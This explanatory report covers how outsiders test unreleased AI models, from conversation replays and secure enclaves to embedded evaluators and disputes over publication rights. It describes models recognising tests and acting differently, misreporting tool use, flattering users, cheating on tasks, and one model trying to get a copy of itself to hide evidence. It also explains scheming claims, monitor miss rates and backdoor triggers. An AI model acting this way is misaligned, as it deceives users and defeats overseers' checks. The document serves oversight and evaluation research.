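The trial was too small because nearly everyone had overestimated how often the novices would succeed. When planning it, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

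Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate's range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit.

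The written benchmarks therefore predicted poorly how much these models would help a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and people in the British study had the same difficulty. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

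The trial itself was partly a simulation, because participants did the steps as separate tasks and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. A trial of today's models might well find more benefit.

Testers could run such a trial confidentially, with participants under contract. But the trial took eight weeks, twice the longest period of access that Charnock and colleagues knew of any AI company giving outsiders. Evaluators who have only a week must use written tests instead.

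### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a truck on a test track, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. A model that recognizes it is being tested has what is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model then behaves differently from how it would in use, the test results are no longer valid.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers collected GPT-5.2's work on a range of standard tests and in real conversations with users, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to say which was which. For every group of tests, the copies identified at least 98.9% of the work as coming from a test. They also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often ones in which a user was informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The clues were mostly obvious,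 such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The model stated that it was in a test 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, 0.018% of the time in real conversations, and never in tests of ability such as mathematics and programming.

These figures measure how often the model recognised a test, and there is less evidence on how much its behaviour changed as a result. An automated monitor judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in tests for misbehaviour than in replayed user conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity and made it act more as it would in use. This suggests that awareness can change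 behaviour, but neither result measures how large the effect is across current models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Testers can try to avoid this by making tests look like ordinary use, and the most convincing material for such tests is text that users have actually written.

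### Replaying users' conversations

OpenAI's researchers built such a test from ChatGPT conversations. It works like this:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and the researchers calculate how common each one is.
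5. After release, they check real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Replaying real conversations suits a secretive developer because a model can answer real questions without any user seeing it. The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. The copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared forecasts from replayed conversations with those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations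 correctly predicted the direction in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven.

Replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. This simpler forecast gave the better estimate for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying conversations did better in eight of the 11 cases where behaviour changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

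The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the software setups used for testing and for serving customers. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

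Replaying real messages can still miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Replays do reproduce the vague and incomplete questions that caused trouble in the British medical study, but the test stops after one reply, so it can't show what people do with the answer.

Agents are harder to test this way because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, which is also why companies now run some tests without live internet access. OpenAI's researchers had another AI model simulate the responses that the agent would have received. When that model had a copy of the original code, past responses and read-only access to some services, an AI judge could not tell the simulated sessions from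 real ones. When the model lacked these aids, the judge picked out the simulated session about 88% of the time.

Privacy limits which conversations developers can replay and who can replay them. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, its programming product and, for technical reasons, anything with an attached file. The forecasts may therefore miss problems that arise mainly in confidential work. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. A company can therefore test a secret model realistically, but outsiders have to trust its results.

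Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of private usage data by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough check, but the evaluator still needs access to the unreleased model.

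### The GPT-4o update

Trying a product on real users does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

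OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several ways the company tested an update to ChatGPT. Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared them with people using the old version. It measured how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

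People often enjoy flattery, so these measurements could make the fault look like an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which probably made the flattery worse. None of the tests it required before a release checked for flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. Managers trusted the good numbers over these impressions. Internal testing therefore gave a better warning than the live trial did. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them, which could reveal problems that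 thumbs-up ratings miss.

Secrecy played no clear part. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, but only because it expected the changes to be subtle.

### When simulation does well

Simulation is most reliable when engineers understand the physics. A laboratory rig can repeat one kind of accident thousands of times, but its designers must first know that people have such accidents. Ford devised its Pintle Drop test only after a customer's hitch had damaged a truck bed.

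Checking the simulation against reality under the conditions that matter also helps, and this was easier for the simulated F-35 than for its simulated enemies. Comparing the replayed conversations with real use after release revealed the mismatch behind the 21-fold error, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected cause.

Opponents and users who adapt are much harder to simulate. In 2016, every new problem that operational testing found with weapons' ability to survive an attack involved cybersecurity, where attackers look for what the designers overlooked. But DOT&E had estimated in 2013 that developers could have found about 90% of such weaknesses earlier, so simpler checks would have caught most of them.

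Users also adapt to what a model can do. GPT-5.4 resembled earlier models, and people probably asked it for similar things, so old conversations were a reasonable guide for testing it. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not, people will start making requests that appear in no earlier conversation. A developer can therefore test a modest update fairly well in secret, but has much less evidence to work with when a product changes what people do.

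## How can outsiders test a secret product without exposing it?

OpenAI could replay users' conversations through an unreleased model because it had both the conversations and the model. An outside tester usually has neither and must ask the company to share something it would rather keep secret. The law requires drug companies to show regulators their secrets about new medicines, but most other testers have to negotiate for access.

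### Reading code on a guarded site

British phone companies used a lot of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and officials worried that flaws in it could let attackers spy on the country's networks or shut them down. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearances could look for such flaws by reading Huawei's source code and trying to break into the equipment. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official supervised the work and published a yearly report, so the public learned the main findings without seeing any code.

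The engineers found a lot of bad programming. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in another. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Officials blamed poor engineering, not sabotage by the Chinese state.

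The centre's biggest limitation was that its engineers struggled to confirm they were reading the right code. Phone networks run a program built from the source code, and Huawei's build process made it hard for the engineers to rebuild an identical program. The network could therefore contain a fault that wasn't in the code in Banbury. The centre also could not make Huawei fix anything, and the board complained in 2019 that the company had made no material progress on problems from the year before.

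In 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its chips, and officials doubted they could vouch for the new designs. Testing this way is expensive because the centre's expertise, built up over ten years, applied to only one company's products. Guards and clearances make it hard to copy code, but an engineer can still remember how something works.

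### Testing an AI model remotely

An AI company can keep its model on its own servers and let outsiders use it over the internet. This protects the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. How much a tester can find depends on which operations the company allows.

Testers who use plain queries find the faults they think to look for, but they have little chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the trigger is a particular ten-digit number, each random ten-digit guess has a one in ten billion chance of matching it. Plain queries require little from the company and reveal little about how the model works.

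If a company also shows testers the scores the model gives to every possible next piece of text, they can see rare answers, but they can also learn parts of the model's design. Suppose a model calculates scores for 100,000 possible pieces from 8,000 internal numbers, always by the same multiplications and additions. Every list of scores is then a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. A tester who collects 10,000 lists will find that they can work out about 2,000 of them from the others, and can conclude that the model uses 8,000 internal numbers at that step, which the company never disclosed and a competitor might like to know.

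Retraining lets a tester look for skills that a model has but doesn't show. The tester uploads examples, the company's servers adjust a copy of the model, and the tester checks whether it now does what it previously refused or failed to do. However, examples that remove a model's safeguards would also be useful to a criminal.

The deepest remote access includes activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. A tester can record them while the model makes true and false statements, find a pattern that separates the two, and look for it when the model says something the tester can't check. Gradients show how a small change in one number would change the answer. A tester can use them to search for an input that defeats the safeguards, instead of guessing. But Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with this much access might reconstruct parts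 of the model, or even its weights.

One proposal is for testers to send their analyses to the company's servers and get back the results, while the model's weights stay on those servers. The company can also log everything a tester does and issue accounts that expire. These precautions take staff time to set up, and the company may have few people who know how.

Sometimes a written assurance can replace access. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This took almost no effort and revealed almost nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

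Remote access also exposes the tester's questions, which reach the company's servers in readable form. The company may promise not to keep them. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google has long relied on contracts and on systems that don't log test questions. A tester with questions about cyberattacks or weapons may want a stronger guarantee.

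### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets two parties who don't trust each other use the same computer. The enclave keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't read what is being calculated. A test of an AI model works roughly like this:

1. The company submits the code that runs its model, and the evaluator submits the code that runs the test. Each approves the other's.
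2. The enclave loads the approved code and computes a fingerprint of it, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character. It sends out the fingerprint with a digital signature that shows it came from genuine hardware. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they approved. If the two differ, they stop.
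4. The company sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
6. The enclave releases the results that both parties agreed to release, encrypted for whoever is supposed to get them.

The first step is hard because the code can be secret too. A company's code for running a model contains engineering tricks, and an evaluator's code may show how it grades the answers. Each wants to keep its own code private, but neither should approve the other's code if it might leak secrets. The research digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the designers' solution, which is to break the code into small pieces and black out the sensitive ones. A blacked-out piece may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can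 then be sure that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly what it does.

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version, using software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing data without sharing it. They tested it with GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The computation took just over a minute. The test showed that the procedure ran, but because nothing in it was secret, it couldn't show whether companies would trust the procedure with anything valuable.

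In August 2026 Google became the first company to do so with a proprietary model. Two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI companies, used safety questions that the benchmark maker MLCommons had held in reserve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither organisation could see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

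The protection had gaps. Converting the whole model to open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed hidden without the restrictions described above. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google to some extent that it couldn't see their questions. And they couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published version, a problem similar to the one the engineers in Banbury had.

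Encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, according to an estimate based on measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review were a much larger burden, though they should get easier with practice. However, the pilot used a model small enough to run on one processor, while the largest models need many.

The enclave prevented each side from copying the other's property, so "mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name for the evaluation than the organisers' term, "double-blind". In a double-blind drug trial, like the one for rifaximin, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, whereas AVERI knew it was testing Gemini.

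The pilot was also a modest test of the model. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and the public had been using it since July 2025. A fixed set of questions can't show what confused or malicious people would do with the answers, and the medical and biology studies found that such tests predict this badly. The enclave does make the test more trustworthy, because Google can't train future models on questions it has never seen. Evaluators could also use the same setup to test an unreleased model or run approved analyses of a model's activations, but the pilot included neither.

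### Working inside the company

None of these arrangements would show an outsider how a company uses its own models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider also can't learn from the model alone whether the company's monitors would notice such behaviour.

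Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines embedded evaluators' access as comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The access covers internal systems, documents and conversations with staff. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already do at the sites they inspect.

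METR tried this first, in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

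#### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to give evaluators the same access to systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who assess risks, and to let them talk to staff one to one. They accepted an exception for customers' data. They also asked companies not to choose evaluators they own or do other significant business with, and to protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering findings.

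On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It explained that some safety evidence would help malicious people or competitors if published, so outsiders have to examine it privately and report their conclusions.

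#### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
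| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internals | Models' internal calculations |

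This is less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and OpenAI also approves which of its staff may take part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

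These restrictions matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. An employee might mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, but an evaluator working from a list of approved documents wouldn't know to request that record. A worried employee is also less likely to speak up if management will know about the conversation in advance.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Its caution is partly reasonable, since evaluators with access to Slack would see information about plans, customers and personal matters unrelated to safety. But Altman's promise did not include these limits, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a White House accord,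 without mentioning Altman's stronger one.

The access is still much better than before. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but it will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in 2027.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence for the public than an independent assessment would be.

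#### Apollo's design

An evaluator with access to a whole company could wander through it for months without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer first state its safety claims, and that evaluators then try to verify or disprove them. For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make:

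1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo uses these claims. Checking the first claim requires access to training data and rewards, which a company would probably not send to an outsider's computer. Checking the third requires records of the model's everyday work.

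The claims also depend on one another, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors are poor. If a monitor notices half of all attempts at subversion and a model makes three, there is a 12.5% chance that the monitor misses them all and the record looks clean. Evaluators can test a monitor by staging attempts themselves, much as METR did at Anthropic. If the monitor catches all of 30 staged attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate below about 10%, and the chance of missing three real attempts falls below 0.1%. This assumes that real attempts resemble the staged ones and that missing one doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss the next, and neither would be true if the model had found a blind spot.

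#### What can leak, and what it costs

Embedded evaluators are the hardest outsiders to keep secrets from because they overhear conversations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet them, seat them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site and make them wait before joining a competitor. But working on site also allows a company to show evaluators sensitive files in a locked room that it would never send over the internet.

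Outside testing mainly requires staff time from the companies. OpenAI is also covering Transluce's computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace, though Transluce accepts no payment. A company may also worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal, but that is a risk to the company and hardly a reason for the public to want less access.

### Public trials under code names

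A developer can also let anyone try an unreleased model while hiding who made it. On comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. If a model is unreleased, the site shows a code name instead. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o this way under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

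This lets strangers who have no reason to please the developer ask a secret model whatever they like, and it costs very little. The weights and training methods stay hidden, but the model's existence and abilities don't, and competitors can question it too. Users often try to identify the developer from the model's style or by asking it directly. They also reveal a good deal about themselves through the questions and preferences the developer collects.

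Votes are a poor way to find some faults. A visitor who asks for medical advice may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and the users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it. Public trials are also a bad way to look for dangerous abilities, because anyone who finds one can use it.

Critics object that private trials distort the sites' rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, as *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating gains an advantage over one that tests a single model, even if the variants are equally good. If the ratings of 27 equally good variants have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high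 on average.

Testing several variants is a sensible way to choose one, but publishing the winner's score from those tests introduces bias. A site could remove most of the bias by discarding the trial votes and rating the chosen variant on new ones. It should also check that the company releases the same variant. Meta advertised a high rating for Llama 4 that came from an experimental version, different from the one people could download.

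The table compares the methods. Several can be combined, and an embedded evaluator might well use an enclave for the most sensitive data.

| Method | Secrets it protects | Failures it can find | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on a guarded site | Source code, from competitors and the public | Bad programming and known weaknesses | Faults in the program customers run, if it doesn't match the code |
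| Remote queries | Weights and training methods | Common misbehaviour and easy ways around safeguards | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Remote access to internals | Weights, if the company limits which results leave its servers | Hidden skills, signs of deception and subtler weaknesses in safeguards | Faults in how the company trains, monitors and uses the model |
| Secure enclave | Weights, from the evaluator, and test questions, from the company | Wrong or harmful answers to questions the company has never seen | Problems that appear only with real users or inside the company |
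| Embedded evaluators | Internal information, from the public but only partly from the evaluators | Bad incentives in training, gaps in monitoring and misbehaviour in internal use | Anything the company keeps out of scope |
| Public trial under a code name | The maker's identity, for a while, and the weights | Weaknesses that ordinary users notice and dislike | Harms that users enjoy or can't see |

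## Who decides what outside testers may publish?

An evaluator inside an AI company may learn a great deal but can publish only what the company's contract allows. The company can use that contract to delay a report, cut parts of it or block it.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside testers to submit anything they want to publish and wait for written approval. Testers must also protect OpenAI's confidential information, which includes an unreleased model's outputs and anything they discover by using it. Testers who find a dangerous fault before release therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public. If the company uses the model internally and never releases it, the restriction could last for years, although one excerpt lets testers discuss anything that isn't a trade secret after two years. Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential.

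OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some review is reasonable, because testers can give away a secret without realising it, and a company that couldn't prevent this would share less with them.

The power to block a whole report is more worrying. As an invented example, suppose a company hires five evaluators who each independently have a 50% chance of missing a serious fault. If all five publish, the chance that every report is clean is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the company can block any report it dislikes, the chance that it has at least one clean report to show is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Naming evaluators in advance, as OpenAI did in November 2026, helps because outsiders can then notice if a report never appears, as they can with a registered drug trial.

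### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR worked under such terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risks.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

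| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given, because the tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. METR also based its view of Sol's behaviour partly on incidents OpenAI had told it about, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

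METR relied on OpenAI's information under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. It could also publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

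The published report supports METR's account, since OpenAI approved unflattering findings about cheating and concealment. But neither finding stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. The informal understanding would be harder to keep if an evaluator's conclusion threatened a launch, and the company could then rely on its legal rights instead. METR still called the evaluation "an excellent step forward", because it let both sides try the process without the friction of formal oversight.

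### What Anthropic redacted

METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

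METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was very uncertain about both figures, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The contract with METR allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

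That is a commercial reason, but there may be a safety reason too. If rapid, automated AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be unwise. Unfortunately, the same details would help the public judge how close the danger is.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This is especially a problem here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outsiders can only debate the published test scores, which are also ambiguous. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that the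 estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

The contract protected METR's conclusions much better than its evidence, and redaction did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic published a report in August on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

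### The dispute over publication rights

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies held this position until at least 5 October, though one of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

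The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer might catch someone copying a file, but would also discourage staff from speaking frankly. A ban would be easy to accept if it applied only to individuals, but one that applied to whole organisations would have stopped METR from agreeing to assess OpenAI while it was still working at Anthropic, and few other organisations have METR's experience.

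Another person told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrated this three weeks later.

Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. But according to Stan, Anthropic reserves the right to check and approve reports by firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

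These replies confirm that both companies keep some control. OpenAI's reply differs from the contracts it published in 2025, which do require approval of whole publications. The company may have changed its policy, or it may have been describing how it normally uses a broader legal power. The second explanation would fit METR's experience with Sol.

OpenAI had already published its position on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI holds that assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions", but that companies should have time to fix a problem before publication and may request redactions. A delay makes sense if a report reveals a way to defeat a model's safeguards, because criminals could use it before it is fixed. Engineers keep processor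 flaws under embargo for the same reason. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that a model deceives its users, because criminals would gain little from knowing this and users would want to know.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are allowed to tell them. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the dismissals. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had accused the researchers of giving the information to an outside AI safety organisation.

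Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their side and the company's. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

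OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no specifics. Korbak, not OpenAI, named METR.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared. Someone whose job is to help an evaluator can still reveal something without permission, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against its critics. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made their colleagues less willing to speak openly about safety. That is plausible whoever is right, because employees who don't know which disclosure broke the rules may say as little as possible.

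### The November agreements

OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded evaluators, announced on 16 November, also restrict the use of such conversations. Under Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

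This rule has some merit, since employees can be wrong or pass on rumours. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim might reveal who made it, and few people would want to take that risk so soon after the dismissals.

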